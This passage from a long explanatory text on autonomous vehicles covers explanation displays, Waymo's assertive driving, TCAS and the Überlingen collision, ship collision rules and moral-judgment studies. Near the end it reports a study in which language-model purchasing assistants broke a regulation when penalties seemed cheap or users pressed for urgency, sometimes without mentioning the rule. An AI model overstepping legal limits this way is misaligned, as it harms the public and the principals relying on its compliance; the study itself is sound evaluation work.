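In one case, the car repeatedly stopped beside a traffic cone. The driver blamed the cone, but the screen suggested that the system had wrongly detected a stopped vehicle. The car still stopped in the same place after the team removed the cone. In another case, the car kept stopping just before a passenger pickup area, which the driver blamed. The screen suggested that parked cars nearby were the cause, and the car set off again after the driver moved it farther from them.

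A test with a cyclist showed that people can predict a car's behavior correctly and still misunderstand it. The car stopped for the cyclist every time, but the "close to cyclist" reading stayed below 1 percent. The driver became more cautious and began the tests at lower speeds. That caution was justified because the planner had no information about cyclists and was choosing paths that would have hit this one. Only a separate emergency system was stopping the car. Someone watching from the sidewalk would have learned that the car reliably stops for cyclists, but not that it depended on the emergency system to do so.

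Kenny and colleagues then showed recordings of these events to nine drivers and engineers from Motional, the company whose car the study used, and to 30 members of the public. With the explanations, eight of the nine and 27 of the 30 better understood why the car had acted as it did. People whose understanding improved also tended to get better at predicting what the car would do if the situation changed.

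The largest study tested 100 people online, using recordings from public roads in Las Vegas. In surprising situations, people who saw the explanations predicted the car's behavior about 0.6 standard deviations better than people who didn't. If scores followed a bell curve, the average person with explanations would have done better than about 73 percent of those without. In unsurprising situations, the explanations made no reliable difference.

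This is good evidence that explanations can help people in the car, even though the system identified its concepts with an average accuracy of only 54 percent. It is much weaker evidence about people outside. A cyclist beside the taxi has no display to read and little time to read one, and may only need to know whether the taxi is about to move.

### Waymo becomes more assertive

In late 2025, Waymo's cars began to lose their reputation for being extremely polite. In WUKY's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), an NPR interview, Katherine Bindley recalled that when a Waymo and another car reached a four-way stop together, the Waymo would always let the other driver go first. By December, a Waymo that arrived first was more likely to take its turn.

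Ludwick, the Waymo product director, told Bindley that overly passive cars disrupt traffic and that the company needed more assertive driving to expand in San Francisco. Passengers also had a reason to want it. Jennifer Jeffries, a frequent rider, once spent several minutes stuck behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture. She had avoided taking Waymos downtown, but after the change she found they maneuvered as well as an Uber driver, maybe better.

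Other changes were harder to defend. Bindley reported that one Waymo had changed lanes without signaling, and that two others had switched lanes at the same moment in a tunnel where the startup founder driving behind them had never seen anyone change lanes. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, stopped a Waymo that had made a U-turn in front of a sign forbidding it. At the time, officers in California could not ticket a driverless car. Waymo said that it designs its cars to respect the rules of the road and did not intend them to bend those rules.

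Wilkins, in *Waymo Has Been Reprogramming Its Robotaxis to Drive More Aggressively*, called the change bizarre and argued that it weakened the company's claim that its cars are safe. Waymo reported 91 percent fewer crashes involving serious injuries than human drivers have, but that figure covers miles driven before the change, so it doesn't show whether assertive driving made the cars less safe.

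The change probably made the cars easier to predict at four-way stops, where taking one's turn promptly is lawful and what other drivers expect. Other drivers don't expect an illegal U-turn. San Francisco resident Cossette Drossler had mixed feelings when a friend reported that a Waymo had rolled through a stop sign, which the company says its cars are not designed to do. She didn't want to wait behind a car that stopped completely on an empty street, and she rolled through stop signs herself when it was safe, but she didn't entirely trust a Waymo to judge when it was safe.

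### Fines, threats and easier crossing

Cities could discourage pedestrians from exploiting cars that yield by enforcing traffic law. In the virtual pizza deliveries, Şahin and colleagues found that formal rules and enforcement reduced jaywalking in front of any kind of vehicle. In the crossing game, a pedestrian who is sure that the car will stop gains 1 by stepping out. If the chance of a fine is 2 percent, the fine must exceed 50 to outweigh that gain. If the car's cameras raise the chance to 50 percent, a fine of just over 2 is enough.

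Some participants in the Bristol focus groups expected cameras to deter serious rule-breaking for this reason. But the cameras would also put everyone on the street under surveillance. Fines would not deter people who use a crosswalk lawfully, who are only taking the priority that human drivers often deny them.

Another answer is to make the car slightly less predictable. Camara and Fox argue that a car that always yields could "freeze" on a busy street, unable to move forward. In their model, a small chance that the car will keep going is enough to make some pedestrians wait. They describe this as a credible threat and acknowledge that a car with no other way to discourage people must sometimes cause a crash on purpose. They call that solution undesirable and unethical, and warn that the law might treat a resulting death as premeditated.

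The threat also works only on people who notice and understand it. If a car kept going in one encounter out of 100, it would hit one in 100 of the children who ran out without looking, and the other 99 would learn nothing useful. A designer could try to exempt children, but the car would first have to recognize them.

Camara and Fox therefore look for milder penalties. They mention horns and even jets of water, but their own research concerns cars that come uncomfortably close. A milder penalty has to be more frequent to have the same effect. If a pedestrian minds an uncomfortable approach only three times as much as losing the first turn, stepping out pays until the car keeps going in a quarter of encounters:

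$$(1-q) \times 1 - q \times 3 = 0, \quad \text{so} \quad q = \frac{1}{4}$$

On a busy street, that could frighten many people every day to save passengers a few seconds each. It could also teach pedestrians that an approaching taxi will probably stop even if it looks as if it won't, which would be dangerous when it couldn't. Taking an unused turn or moving off promptly once the road is clear seems a much better way to be assertive, because it doesn't threaten anyone.

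Millard-Ball himself replies that easier crossing may be a benefit. In the table, the pedestrian gains as much by going first as the car does, so a rule that favors the pedestrian doesn't reduce their combined gain in a single encounter. Across a city, the rule could make walking and cycling faster and safer, and persuade some people to drive less. He imagines children playing basketball on residential streets because the cars will always wait.

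Passengers would bear much of the burden. Millard-Ball, quoted in UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*, compares their experience to driving down a street full of unaccompanied five-year-olds. If 20 people stepped out during a trip and each delayed the taxi by six seconds, the passenger would lose two minutes. That delay may be acceptable on a shopping street, but it is harder to justify on a road that buses and ambulances depend on.

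Cities could accept the delay on some streets and move passenger drop-offs to the edges of busy districts. Millard-Ball also describes the option of protecting traffic speeds by removing crosswalks, fencing off sidewalks and fining more jaywalkers. In that case, cars that reliably stop for pedestrians could leave them with fewer places to cross.

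## Collision rules for aircraft and ships

In the crossing game, a pedestrian gains by going first. Two aircraft on a collision course have almost nothing to gain at each other's expense, so their crews only need to avoid moving the same way. Airliners carry a system that coordinates their moves, while ships rely on written rules that leave more to the judgment of the officer on watch.

### One up, one down

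After two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, airlines and regulators began looking for a last-resort system for when air traffic control fails to keep aircraft apart. According to the FAA, the US aviation regulator, early designs that did not need aircraft to cooperate proved impractical. One major problem was that two crews might choose conflicting escape maneuvers unless a reliable radio link connected their aircraft. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) provides that link. The US has required it on airliners with more than 30 seats since the end of 1993.

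TCAS uses the transponders that aircraft already carry for ground radar. It sends out a radio query, and nearby transponders reply, usually with their altitude. The delay in the reply gives the distance, and a directional antenna gives the bearing. After several replies, TCAS can estimate the time left until the aircraft are closest:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{distance}}{\text{closing speed}}$$

TCAS, the collision avoidance system on aircraft, estimates how soon two aircraft will be closest to each other and how soon they will reach the same altitude, and acts only when both times are short. It also uses fixed limits on distance and altitude to cover aircraft that are close together but converging slowly. Between 20,000 and 42,000 feet, TCAS warns the crew about traffic at 48 seconds and issues an instruction at 35 seconds. For two jets closing at 720 knots, the warning comes at 9.6 nautical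 miles and the instruction at 7. Longer times would give more protection but also cause more needless alarms.

TCAS chooses the instruction by modelling a climb and a descent and comparing the separation each would produce. It then sends a message that limits the other aircraft's TCAS to the opposite direction. Usually one aircraft's system detects the threat slightly earlier, and the other's then selects the opposite direction. If both choose at the same moment and pick the same direction, the aircraft with the higher transponder address reverses its choice, an arbitrary rule that works because every aircraft follows it.

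TCAS is designed for a pilot who responds within five seconds and climbs or descends at 1,500 feet per minute, which moves an aircraft about 700 feet by the time the jets meet. If both jets start level and both crews obey, they could pass 1,400 feet apart, although TCAS would instruct them to level off once they had enough separation. If one crew obeys and the other stays level, the gap is 700 feet. If both descend at the same rate, they have no vertical separation.

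The FAA's safety studies found that TCAS would reduce near-collisions by more than 90%, even though it would cause a few. That result assumes that pilots respond in the way the software was designed for.

TCAS is close to a working version of the microdirectives that Casey and Niblett predicted, because a machine sends each crew a simple command that fits the situation. Nobody can predict whether a particular aircraft will climb, but each crew knows that the other will receive the opposite instruction, and needs to know little else about the other's plans.

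### Überlingen

On the night of July 1, 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner with 69 people aboard was flying from Moscow to Barcelona. A Boeing 757 cargo jet with two pilots was flying from Bergamo, Italy, to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet, on courses that crossed near Überlingen, a German town on Lake Constance.

A controller in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft. According to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency, he was alone because his colleague had gone to rest, a practice that management had tolerated for years. He was working at two screens and handling a delayed Airbus on another frequency. Technical work had disabled the visual conflict alert and the direct phone lines. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision and tried to phone Zurich eleven times but could not get through.

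| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | Controller begins an instruction to descend | |
| 36 | Crew starts to descend; TCAS instructs a climb | TCAS instructs a descent, which the pilot begins two seconds later |
| 29 | Controller repeats the instruction; crew acknowledges it | |
| 22 | | TCAS instructs a faster descent |
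| 13 | | Crew reports the descent, but the controller does not hear |
| 8 | TCAS instructs a faster climb | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

When the Tupolev's copilot pointed out the instruction to climb, the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The pilot at the controls pulled back briefly, and the descent stopped getting steeper, but then the controller repeated his order to descend. He also told the crew that the other aircraft was to their right, when it was to their left. The navigator thought it would pass beneath them. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

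The BFU named two immediate causes. The controller noticed the conflict too late to keep the required separation, and the Tupolev's crew descended against the instruction from TCAS. But the investigators also concluded that the controller's instruction, though late, would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not intervened. TCAS would probably also have prevented it if both crews had obeyed its instructions, but the Tupolev's crew followed the controller while the other crew followed TCAS.

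International regulations and manuals on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, and the Tupolev's operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions. The two crews were in effect ranking TCAS and the controller differently. The Tupolev's crew may have thought it sensible to trust a controller with radar, but they failed to consider that TCAS had very likely given the Boeing the opposite instruction to theirs.

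### Stricter pilots, more flexible software

Three months after the collision, BFU recommended that ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, require pilots to follow a TCAS instruction whatever a controller says before, during or after it. In 2004, BFU added that pilots should never maneuver opposite to the instruction.

The FAA's guidance now sets the same order of priority. It lets a crew depart from a TCAS instruction if obeying would endanger the flight, or if the crew has definitely seen the other aircraft and can keep clear of it. Controllers must not contradict an instruction once a crew has reported following it. Spoken warnings about the ground and sudden wind changes take priority over those from TCAS. These are ranked rules with stated exceptions. The exception for seeing the other aircraft needs care, because the Tupolev's commander had said almost a minute before the collision that the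 other aircraft was in sight.

The software also changed. The version then in use, 7.0, could reverse an instruction between two aircraft with TCAS, but it worked badly when one pilot disobeyed. Both aircraft could end up climbing or descending together at nearly the same altitude. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018), which has long helped test the software, traces the proposed correction to 2004, after European observations of the weakness. The standard for version 7.1, which includes new reversal logic, followed in June 2008. According to the SKYbrary article *TCAS II version 7.1*, this version is now mandatory in European airspace.

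The rule for pilots became stricter, but version 7.1 of the software no longer relies on them to obey it. In a similar encounter, the Boeing's crew could hear "climb, climb now" while the Tupolev was still descending. The Tupolev's TCAS would then switch to a descent, matching what its crew was already doing. The system allows only one such reversal in each encounter, so it cannot adjust again if a crew changes its mind.

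Version 7.1 also replaced the instruction "adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "level off, level off." The old instruction always meant that the crew should climb or descend more slowly, but some pilots did the opposite. Leveling off is sometimes a bigger change than safety requires, but pilots are less likely to misunderstand the new instruction.

TCAS's successor, ACAS X, replaces much of the handwritten logic with calculation. Engineers supply a probabilistic model of how aircraft move and set penalties for near-collisions and needless alarms. Before any flight, a computer works through the possible encounters and stores the penalty for each instruction in tables, which the onboard system uses during an encounter. No pilot could memorize those tables, but crews still hear short commands and know that the two aircraft should receive opposite ones.

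### Holding course at sea

The 1972 International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea assign roles to ships without any exchange of messages. Suppose two cargo ships are on courses that cross at right angles. The ship with the other on its right must give way. It should turn early, and far enough for the other crew to notice, usually to the right so that it passes behind. The other ship, called the stand-on vessel, must hold its course and speed so that the give-way vessel can plan around it.

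Rule 17 changes the stand-on vessel's duty as the danger grows. The stand-on vessel may maneuver once the give-way vessel is clearly not taking proper action. It must do whatever will best help avoid a collision once the ships are so close that the give-way vessel can no longer prevent one alone. If it acts before then, it should avoid turning left where it can, because the give-way vessel may finally be turning right and the two could collide.

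The regulations set no distances for the start of each stage. At 6 nautical miles apart, these ships have about 17 minutes before they meet, whereas the two jets would have 30 seconds. The compulsory stage begins at about 0.7 nautical miles if the give-way ship needs two minutes to turn clear, and at about 1.4 if it needs four. The officer on the stand-on vessel therefore has to estimate how well the other ship can turn, perhaps at night, from its lights and radar echo.

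Rule 2 goes further and allows a ship to depart from any of the rules when special circumstances require it to avoid immediate danger. This exception resembles the necessity defense, but it is part of the rulebook. Under Rule 2, following the rules also does not excuse anyone who neglects the precautions that ordinary good seamanship requires, so a ship's officer cannot defend a collision just by pointing out that the ship was the stand-on vessel.

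### Turning the ship rules into software

Programmers have been able to write the basic roles as logic. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025), which concerns a planner that learns by trial and error, expresses the give-way duty roughly as

$$\text{always}\big(\text{lasting encounter} \Rightarrow \text{turn within } t_m \;\wedge\; \text{no collision course within } 2t_m\big)$$

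If $t_m$ were three minutes, a ship that turned after two minutes but was still on a collision course after six would have broken the rule. The regulations require only action in good time, so the programmer has to set the deadline.

The type of encounter also depends on a numerical threshold. *Staying on Spec* (2026), which describes software that monitors in real time whether an autonomous ship is obeying the rules, treats a vessel within 10 degrees of straight ahead as meeting the ship head-on and one approaching from farther to the right as crossing. In a head-on meeting both ships should turn right, but in a crossing only one has to give way. With an error of two degrees, the software on two ships could therefore apply different rules. Under the regulations, a crew in doubt should assume a head-on meeting. This is a good default because a give-way vessel would normally turn right anyway,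 so turning right is usually safe even if the guess is wrong.

Some researchers try to preserve the vagueness instead. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) describes systems based on fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. These systems combine distance, relative speed and maneuvering ability into advice such as "strongly avoid" or "slightly adjust." A remote operator can easily understand this advice, but a slight adjustment may not be visible from the other ship, and the regulations require a change that others can readily see.

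A harder problem arises when three ships head for the same point from directions 120 degrees apart. Each sees one ship 30 degrees to its right, for which it must turn, and another 30 degrees to its left, for which it must hold its course, and it cannot do both. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (2026) points out that the regulations give rules only for pairs of vessels, and presents what it calls the first systematic way to extend them to any number. Like Censi and colleagues' rulebooks, its approach allows a partial ranking of goals. The paper reads Rule 2 as ranking collision avoidance above strict compliance with the roles.

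That ranking establishes what the ships should try hardest to avoid, but not which of them should turn. Officers on three crewed ships might decide that by radio or by watching who moves first. Software on three ships from different companies would need the same method, or at least methods that produce compatible turns. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (November 2026) described interpreting the regulations and turning them into algorithms as continuing challenges, although it found the reasoning of rule-based systems relatively transparent.

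### A code for autonomous ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, adopted its first code for autonomous ships in May 2026. The code took effect on July 1, but it is voluntary and covers only cargo ships. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) gives a timetable under which governments would adopt a mandatory version by July 2030, which would take effect in January 2032.

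That timetable may slip. IMO's *Report Of The Maritime Safety Committee On Its 111Th Session* records that several delegations called the 2032 date unrealistic and suggested 2036. The mandatory version is supposed to draw on a trial phase, but the working group ran out of time to discuss how to conduct it and left the matter to the committee's December 2026 session.

IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) requires autonomous ships to comply with the same 1972 collision regulations as other ships and to have the means to act on them. An officer on a crewed ship can therefore expect the same conduct from an autonomous ship as from any other. The code also prohibits avoiding one collision with a maneuver that creates an intolerable risk to other ships. Ford's engineers put a similar limit on swerving cars.

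The master, who commands the ship, remains responsible at all times, even when working from an office ashore. Only one master may be responsible for a ship at any given moment, so two people cannot give it conflicting orders with equal authority. The code also requires an override that works immediately and independently of the navigation software. This helps if the software fails, but a master who takes over halfway through a turn could undo a maneuver that another ship is relying on.

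### From open space to the street

The three settings differ in ways that affect which rules can work.

| | Air | Sea | Road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | Usually two aircraft | Two or more vessels of very different sizes | Cars, cyclists and pedestrians, often several at once |
| Time to respond | About half a minute | Often many minutes | Often a second or two |
| Training | Professional crews | Ship's officers, but also amateur sailors | Licensed drivers, but untrained pedestrians and children |
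| Shared equipment | Transponders and paired instructions | Radar and radio, but no paired instructions | Little or none |
| Escape | Up or down | A turn, if the water is deep and wide enough | Braking, or a narrow gap |

Paired instructions would not work for the cyclist beside the double-parked van, who has no device to receive them. TCAS likewise offers no protection against an aircraft without a working transponder.

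Unlike an airliner, a car can also stop, so a taxi that can't tell whether a cyclist will give way usually doesn't need to predict the cyclist's choice and make the opposite one. A rule requiring complete trust in a machine's instruction is therefore less necessary on the road than in the air.

The problem of competing authorities does carry over to autonomous taxis. A taxi's own collision check, a remote helper and a police officer may all direct it at once. Even if each instruction is safe, following parts of two of them could cause a crash. Companies and regulators need to agree beforehand on an order of priority. That order should be the same for every company's taxis, since a police officer in the road won't know whose software is driving the approaching taxi.

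Shipping and aviation have both developed safeguards for when people break the rules. A stand-on vessel normally keeps its course and speed, but it must act once the give-way vessel can no longer avoid a collision alone. The aircraft collision-avoidance system TCAS can reverse its instruction to one pilot if the other pilot doesn't follow theirs. An autonomous taxi that has priority similarly needs a response ready for a cyclist who rides out anyway, as Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) model requires.

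The regulations for ships also warn against a series of small changes of course, because other crews may not notice them. This warning is useful for the taxi behind the van. If the taxi creeps forward for a better view, a cyclist coming up on the left could easily think it is pulling out.

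## Can a machine's moral judgment be specified and tested?

Anyone can check from video whether a driverless taxi crept forward beside a cyclist, but it is harder to check whether that was the right decision. An examiner would need a standard to judge the decision against, some assurance that the taxi had perceived the street correctly, and evidence that it would decide the same way in a similar situation.

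### Forty million answers

The Moral Machine, which MIT researchers put online in 2016, was the largest attempt to find out what people want from driverless cars. Each visitor saw thirteen dilemmas in which a car was certain to kill someone, and chose whether the car should stay on course or swerve. The survey collected 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories, according to *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025).

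The dilemmas varied nine factors, including the characters' age, social status and number, and whether they were crossing legally. The researchers measured how much each factor changed people's choices on average, with the others held constant. If people spared young characters 60 percent of the time and old characters 45 percent, the effect of age would be 15 percentage points. The strongest preferences worldwide were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

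These preferences varied a good deal in strength between countries. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) gives scores for four of them, on a scale from 0 (the weakest preference among the 117 countries ranked) to 1 (the strongest).

| Preference for sparing | USA | Mexico | China | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More people | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
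| Younger people | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| People of higher status | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.37 |

Japan's score of zero means that people there cared less about the number of lives saved than people in every other ranked country, not that they were indifferent to it. A company that used these answers as its target would still have to decide whether the same car should behave differently in Tokyo and Mexico City.

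Researchers have since used the survey to test software. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes giving language models 10,000 generated dilemmas and calculating how far each model's preferences are from the human ones:

$$D = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{9} (m_k - h_k)^2}$$

Here $m_k$ is the effect of factor $k$ on the model's choices, and $h_k$ is its effect on people's. A small $D$ means that the model's choices resemble the average respondent's. But a ten-point gap on physical fitness counts as much as a ten-point gap on humans versus pets, and the average respondent may be wrong about both. Tolmeijer and colleagues cite the objection that using such benchmarks confuses what people prefer on average with what is morally correct.

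The survey's method has other weaknesses. Its creators conceded that it assumed the car could identify everyone and predict with complete certainty who would die, which they called technologically unrealistic. Visitors also had only two options and unlimited time to choose. Tolmeijer and colleagues got different results when they added time pressure and a "no preference" option and drew the scenes more realistically. They concluded that researchers should stop looking for agreement on the right answer and instead ask which behavior people find unacceptable.

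The differences between countries may also matter less for ordinary driving, since Krügel and Uhl found similar preferences about everyday risk in all eight countries they studied.

### A bad parent at a yellow light

Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026), in *Goodness behind a wheel*, studied judgments about ordinary traffic. They used a model in which people judge an event by the person's character (the agent), what the person did (the deed) and what resulted (the consequence). In one story, a caring or abusive parent rushing a child to school reaches a yellow light and either stops or speeds up to beat the red. The child then either arrives on time or misses school because of a minor collision.

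In the first study, 457 professional ethicists either read such stories or watched them as computer-generated videos. In the second, 146 students watched on a 360-degree screen. Everyone rated the driver's conduct from 1 to 10. The table shows how many points each feature added to the students' personal ratings.

| Feature | Ethicists, text | Ethicists, video | Students, 360° screen |
|---|---|---|---|
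| Good character instead of bad | +1.1 | +3.7 | +3.3 |
| Obeying the rule instead of breaking it | −1.4 | +1.7 | +0.9 |
| No collision instead of a collision | +2.0 | +0.1 | +0.7 |

The driver's character mattered most overall. This finding is hard to apply to a driverless taxi, which has no character, although Cecchini and colleagues suggest that hard braking or a courteous pause can make a car seem aggressive or kind. They used extreme characters, including a violent animal hater, which probably exaggerated the effect. All the drivers were human, so the results are only indirect evidence about what people want from automated cars.

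The ratings for obeying traffic rules are more troubling because they depended on how the scenario was presented. Ethicists who watched a driver break a rule disapproved, while those who read about it rated the rule-breaker higher than the driver who obeyed. Cecchini and colleagues did not expect this and have no compelling explanation. Perhaps readers saw running a yellow light as a minor breach of convention. *How does the method change what we measure?* had earlier found text and virtual reality broadly comparable, but it used life-and-death dilemmas. For ordinary driving, an engineer who set a target using written surveys could reach the opposite conclusion about traffic rules from one who used video.

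In the first study, the ethicists' preferred moral theories had no detectable effect on how they weighed character, rules and outcomes. For low-stakes driving, engineers may therefore not have to settle which theory is right before asking people what a car should do.

### Thirteen kinds of reasons

Experts on automated driving may not be a better source than the public, because their answers may depend on their field. Suryana and colleagues asked 18 specialists what the car behind the slow cyclist would do next, and some also volunteered what it should do. Several thought it should cross the double yellow line and overtake. The only one who said it should stay behind the cyclist was also the only specialist in the legal aspects of automated vehicles. A panel of traffic lawyers might well have been less willing to let the car cross the line.

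Suryana and colleagues identified thirteen kinds of reasons for a car's behavior across the interviews, such as safety, legality, fairness, comfort and the environment. The list is useful to designers, but it doesn't determine what the car should do, because the same reason can support opposite actions. One specialist thought safety meant avoiding a risky maneuver, while another thought it meant overtaking, because a slow car disrupts the traffic behind it. Some added that a cyclist may find it stressful to be followed closely by a car.

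The specialists put safety first and usually favored practical concerns over legality when the two conflicted. These preferences nearly form a ranking, but Suryana and colleagues found that the specialists' priorities changed with the context, and concluded that a fixed order would be hard to build. For the van, the interviews support letting the taxi cross when the lane is clear, but they don't establish how clear it has to be.

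### Learning the target from ratings

If people can't write the target down, software might learn it from their reactions. In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried this with 200 simulated unavoidable crashes in which a car had to stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. They had a written target, to choose the action that hit the fewest pedestrians. Separately, two raters with no training in ethics picked the more ethical action from each pair they were shown. A model learned to predict these choices, and its predictions supplied most of the reward for training the car.

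The trained system matched the written target in only 42.5 percent of the test situations. Swerving left every time would have been correct in half of the full set, but the system never swerved left. When Mbrice and colleagues trained the system on a programmed reward instead of human ratings, its accuracy peaked at 90.3 percent.

The researchers conclude that the raters rewarded self-sacrifice over saving the most lives, and that the system faithfully learned ethics as people practice it. That is possible, but they also report that the reward model had fitted noise in the ratings, and two raters are too few to tell a moral view from a personal quirk. Because the system can be scored only against the written target, no one can tell from a low score whether it learned the raters' values well or badly.

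### When the numbers are wrong

Even with an agreed target, a car has to apply it to a street it perceives imperfectly. Suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of the taxi. If the taxi brakes in its lane, it has a 40 percent chance of hitting the pedestrian at low speed, with a harm of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. If it swerves onto the sidewalk, it will miss the pedestrian but may hit a bystander, with a harm of 0.8. The taxi puts the chance of that at 10 percent. The expected harms are

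$$\text{brake: } 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.12 \qquad \text{swerve: } 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.08$$

so the taxi swerves. But if somebody is standing in a dark doorway and the true chance of hitting a bystander is 20 percent, the expected harm of swerving is 0.16 and the taxi should have braked. The answer changes at 15 percent, so an error of just over five points is enough to reverse it. A mistake about the pedestrian can do the same. If there is an even chance that the "pedestrian" is a plastic bag, the expected harm of braking falls to 0.06, and braking is again the better choice.

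Uncertainty alone doesn't make such a calculation unreliable. If events to which the taxi assigns a 10 percent probability happen one time in ten, its estimates already account for that uncertainty. The danger is systematic error in the estimates, and *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) names perception and classification errors as the main failure modes of automated vehicles in service.

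Errors in estimating harm matter more when a planner chooses among many paths. Suppose it compares 100 paths that all have a true expected harm of 0.10, and its estimates are typically off by 0.02 in either direction. It will pick the path whose harm it underestimates most. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, that path's estimated harm will average about 0.05, half the true figure. Neighboring paths usually share some of their errors, so the real effect should be smaller, but a planner that minimizes estimated risk will still tend to favor paths whose risk it has underestimated. This applies to any planner that distributes risk among road users.

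### Brake and stay in the lane

People seem to take this sort of uncertainty into account. Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues (2019), in *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?*, gave 872 people a choice much like the taxi's. A car could brake in its lane and risk hitting a pedestrian, or swerve and risk hitting a bystander on the sidewalk. The chance of hitting the pedestrian was 20, 50 or 80 percent, while the chance of hitting the bystander was either 50 percent or unknown.

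*To crash or swerve?* (2018), a summary from the Society for Risk Analysis, reports that nobody chose to swerve when staying in the lane posed a 20 percent risk to a pedestrian and swerving posed a 50 percent risk to a bystander. When both risks were 50 percent, people still found staying in the lane more acceptable, although the expected harm was the same. When the bystander's risk was unknown, about 70 percent wanted the car to stay in its lane. Kahl (2021), in *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars*, reports that when the bystander's risk was unknown, people preferred an automated car to stay in its lane even if it had an 80 percent chance of hitting the pedestrian, but did not expect the same of human drivers.

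Meder and colleagues conclude that people regard an emergency stop in the lane as a reasonable default, even where it does not minimize the expected loss. Engineers favor it for their own reasons. Kahl quotes one who explained that a car's information is more certain about what is directly in front of it, and that it controls braking more precisely than swerving. The default also needs no information about the sidewalk, and other people can learn to expect it. It resembles the simple emergency rules that Bryant Walker Smith proposed.

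But most people would abandon the default when the difference in risk is large enough. According to the transportation research group Mobility Lab, when the risk to the pedestrian was known to be higher than the risk to the bystander, 66 percent wanted the automated car to swerve, compared with 75 percent for a human driver.

A default for emergencies, such as braking, also leaves most driving undecided. For example, it doesn't determine how much room a taxi should leave when passing a cyclist. Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, argue that "hitting the brakes" cannot settle how a car should distribute risk in everyday traffic. In their representative survey in Germany, people were willing to accept some risk themselves for the benefit of others, and did not simply want cars to avoid collisions.

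### Judging a swerve by its outcome

In a second experiment, with 766 people, Meder and colleagues told participants what happened after the car acted. If the car had stayed in its lane, a collision made no difference to people's views about what it should have done. If it had swerved, about 40 percent favored swerving when nobody was hit, but fewer than 20 percent did when there was a collision.

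This is a hindsight effect, since the car had the same information either way. Hindsight makes ratings collected after crashes a poor source of training data. Two identical swerves could get opposite labels because one bystander stepped back in time, so the software would be trained on differences due to chance. An examiner can avoid this by judging the decision on the information available to the car, before learning the outcome.

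The effect also gives companies a reason to prefer braking over swerving, one that has little to do with safety. If staying in the lane and swerving were equally risky, the public would more readily forgive a crash in which the car stayed in its lane. A company might therefore keep its cars in their lanes even when swerving would hurt fewer people.

### The same rule, worded differently

A machine with a good target and good information could still apply its judgment unevenly. The clearest recent evidence comes from office software, not vehicles. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve language models as purchasing assistants.

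Each assistant had to recommend a supplier for printer toner. Its instructions mentioned an environmental regulation on purchases over $1,000. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800 but lacked the environmental certificate, while the cheapest certified one charged $5,200. The researchers then varied the regulation's wording and what they said about enforcement.

When the instructions said the state "requires" certified suppliers and mentioned no penalty, ten of the twelve models complied every time. Across all wordings and penalties, compliance ranged from 43.5 percent for the worst model to 89.5 percent for the best. Neither benchmark scores nor the developers' descriptions of their training methods predicted which models would comply most often.

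Mentioning a small penalty could reduce compliance. When the researchers added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, one model, Gemini 3 Flash, went from complying every time to 34 percent of the time. The certified supplier cost exactly $2,400 more, so breaking the rule was profitable unless an audit was certain. With a large fine and a likely audit, the model again complied every time. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of daycare centers, where parents picked up their children late more often after the centers introduced a fine, apparently because they saw it as a price.

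Other companies' experiences also affected compliance. With a neutral statement of the regulation and a weak penalty, Grok 4.1 Fast complied 8 percent of the time, but this rose to 92 percent when it learned that another company had been fined. Deadlines reduced compliance the most. Under the same neutral wording and weak penalty, every model complied 9 percent of the time or less when an employee said the purchase was urgent. An explicit instruction to obey the law whatever the user asked fully restored compliance in only one of the twelve models.

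Most motion planners don't process language, so these percentages don't apply directly to a taxi. Ten of the twelve models were open-weight models that a company might adapt for itself, and the strongest current models may do better. But driving systems increasingly include models that handle language, and a taxi may receive messages from a passenger or a remote helper. The study suggests that tests of whether the taxi treats the same van consistently should also vary what the passenger says. If the taxi accepts a smaller gap in traffic because its passenger is late for a flight, its judgment depends on something irrelevant to the cyclist's safety.

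The models' explanations would have helped an auditor somewhat. In 96 percent of the violations, the model mentioned the regulation before recommending an action that broke it. In the other 4 percent, the model didn't mention the regulation at all, and two of the most compliant models had the highest share of these violations. A low violation rate therefore didn't mean that the remaining violations were easy to find.

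### Proofs, scenarios and samples

Engineers can sometimes prove that software obeys a written rule. Suppose the rule forbids crossing a solid line on the car's left, and a checking program rejects any path that breaks it. An engineer can try to prove that the whole car stays to the right of the line on every path the program accepts. A proof covers every possible path, including those nobody thought to test. But it relies on the car's estimate of where the line is. If the car's map puts the line 30 centimeters too far left, the car can cross the real line by up to 30 centimeters without contradicting the proof.

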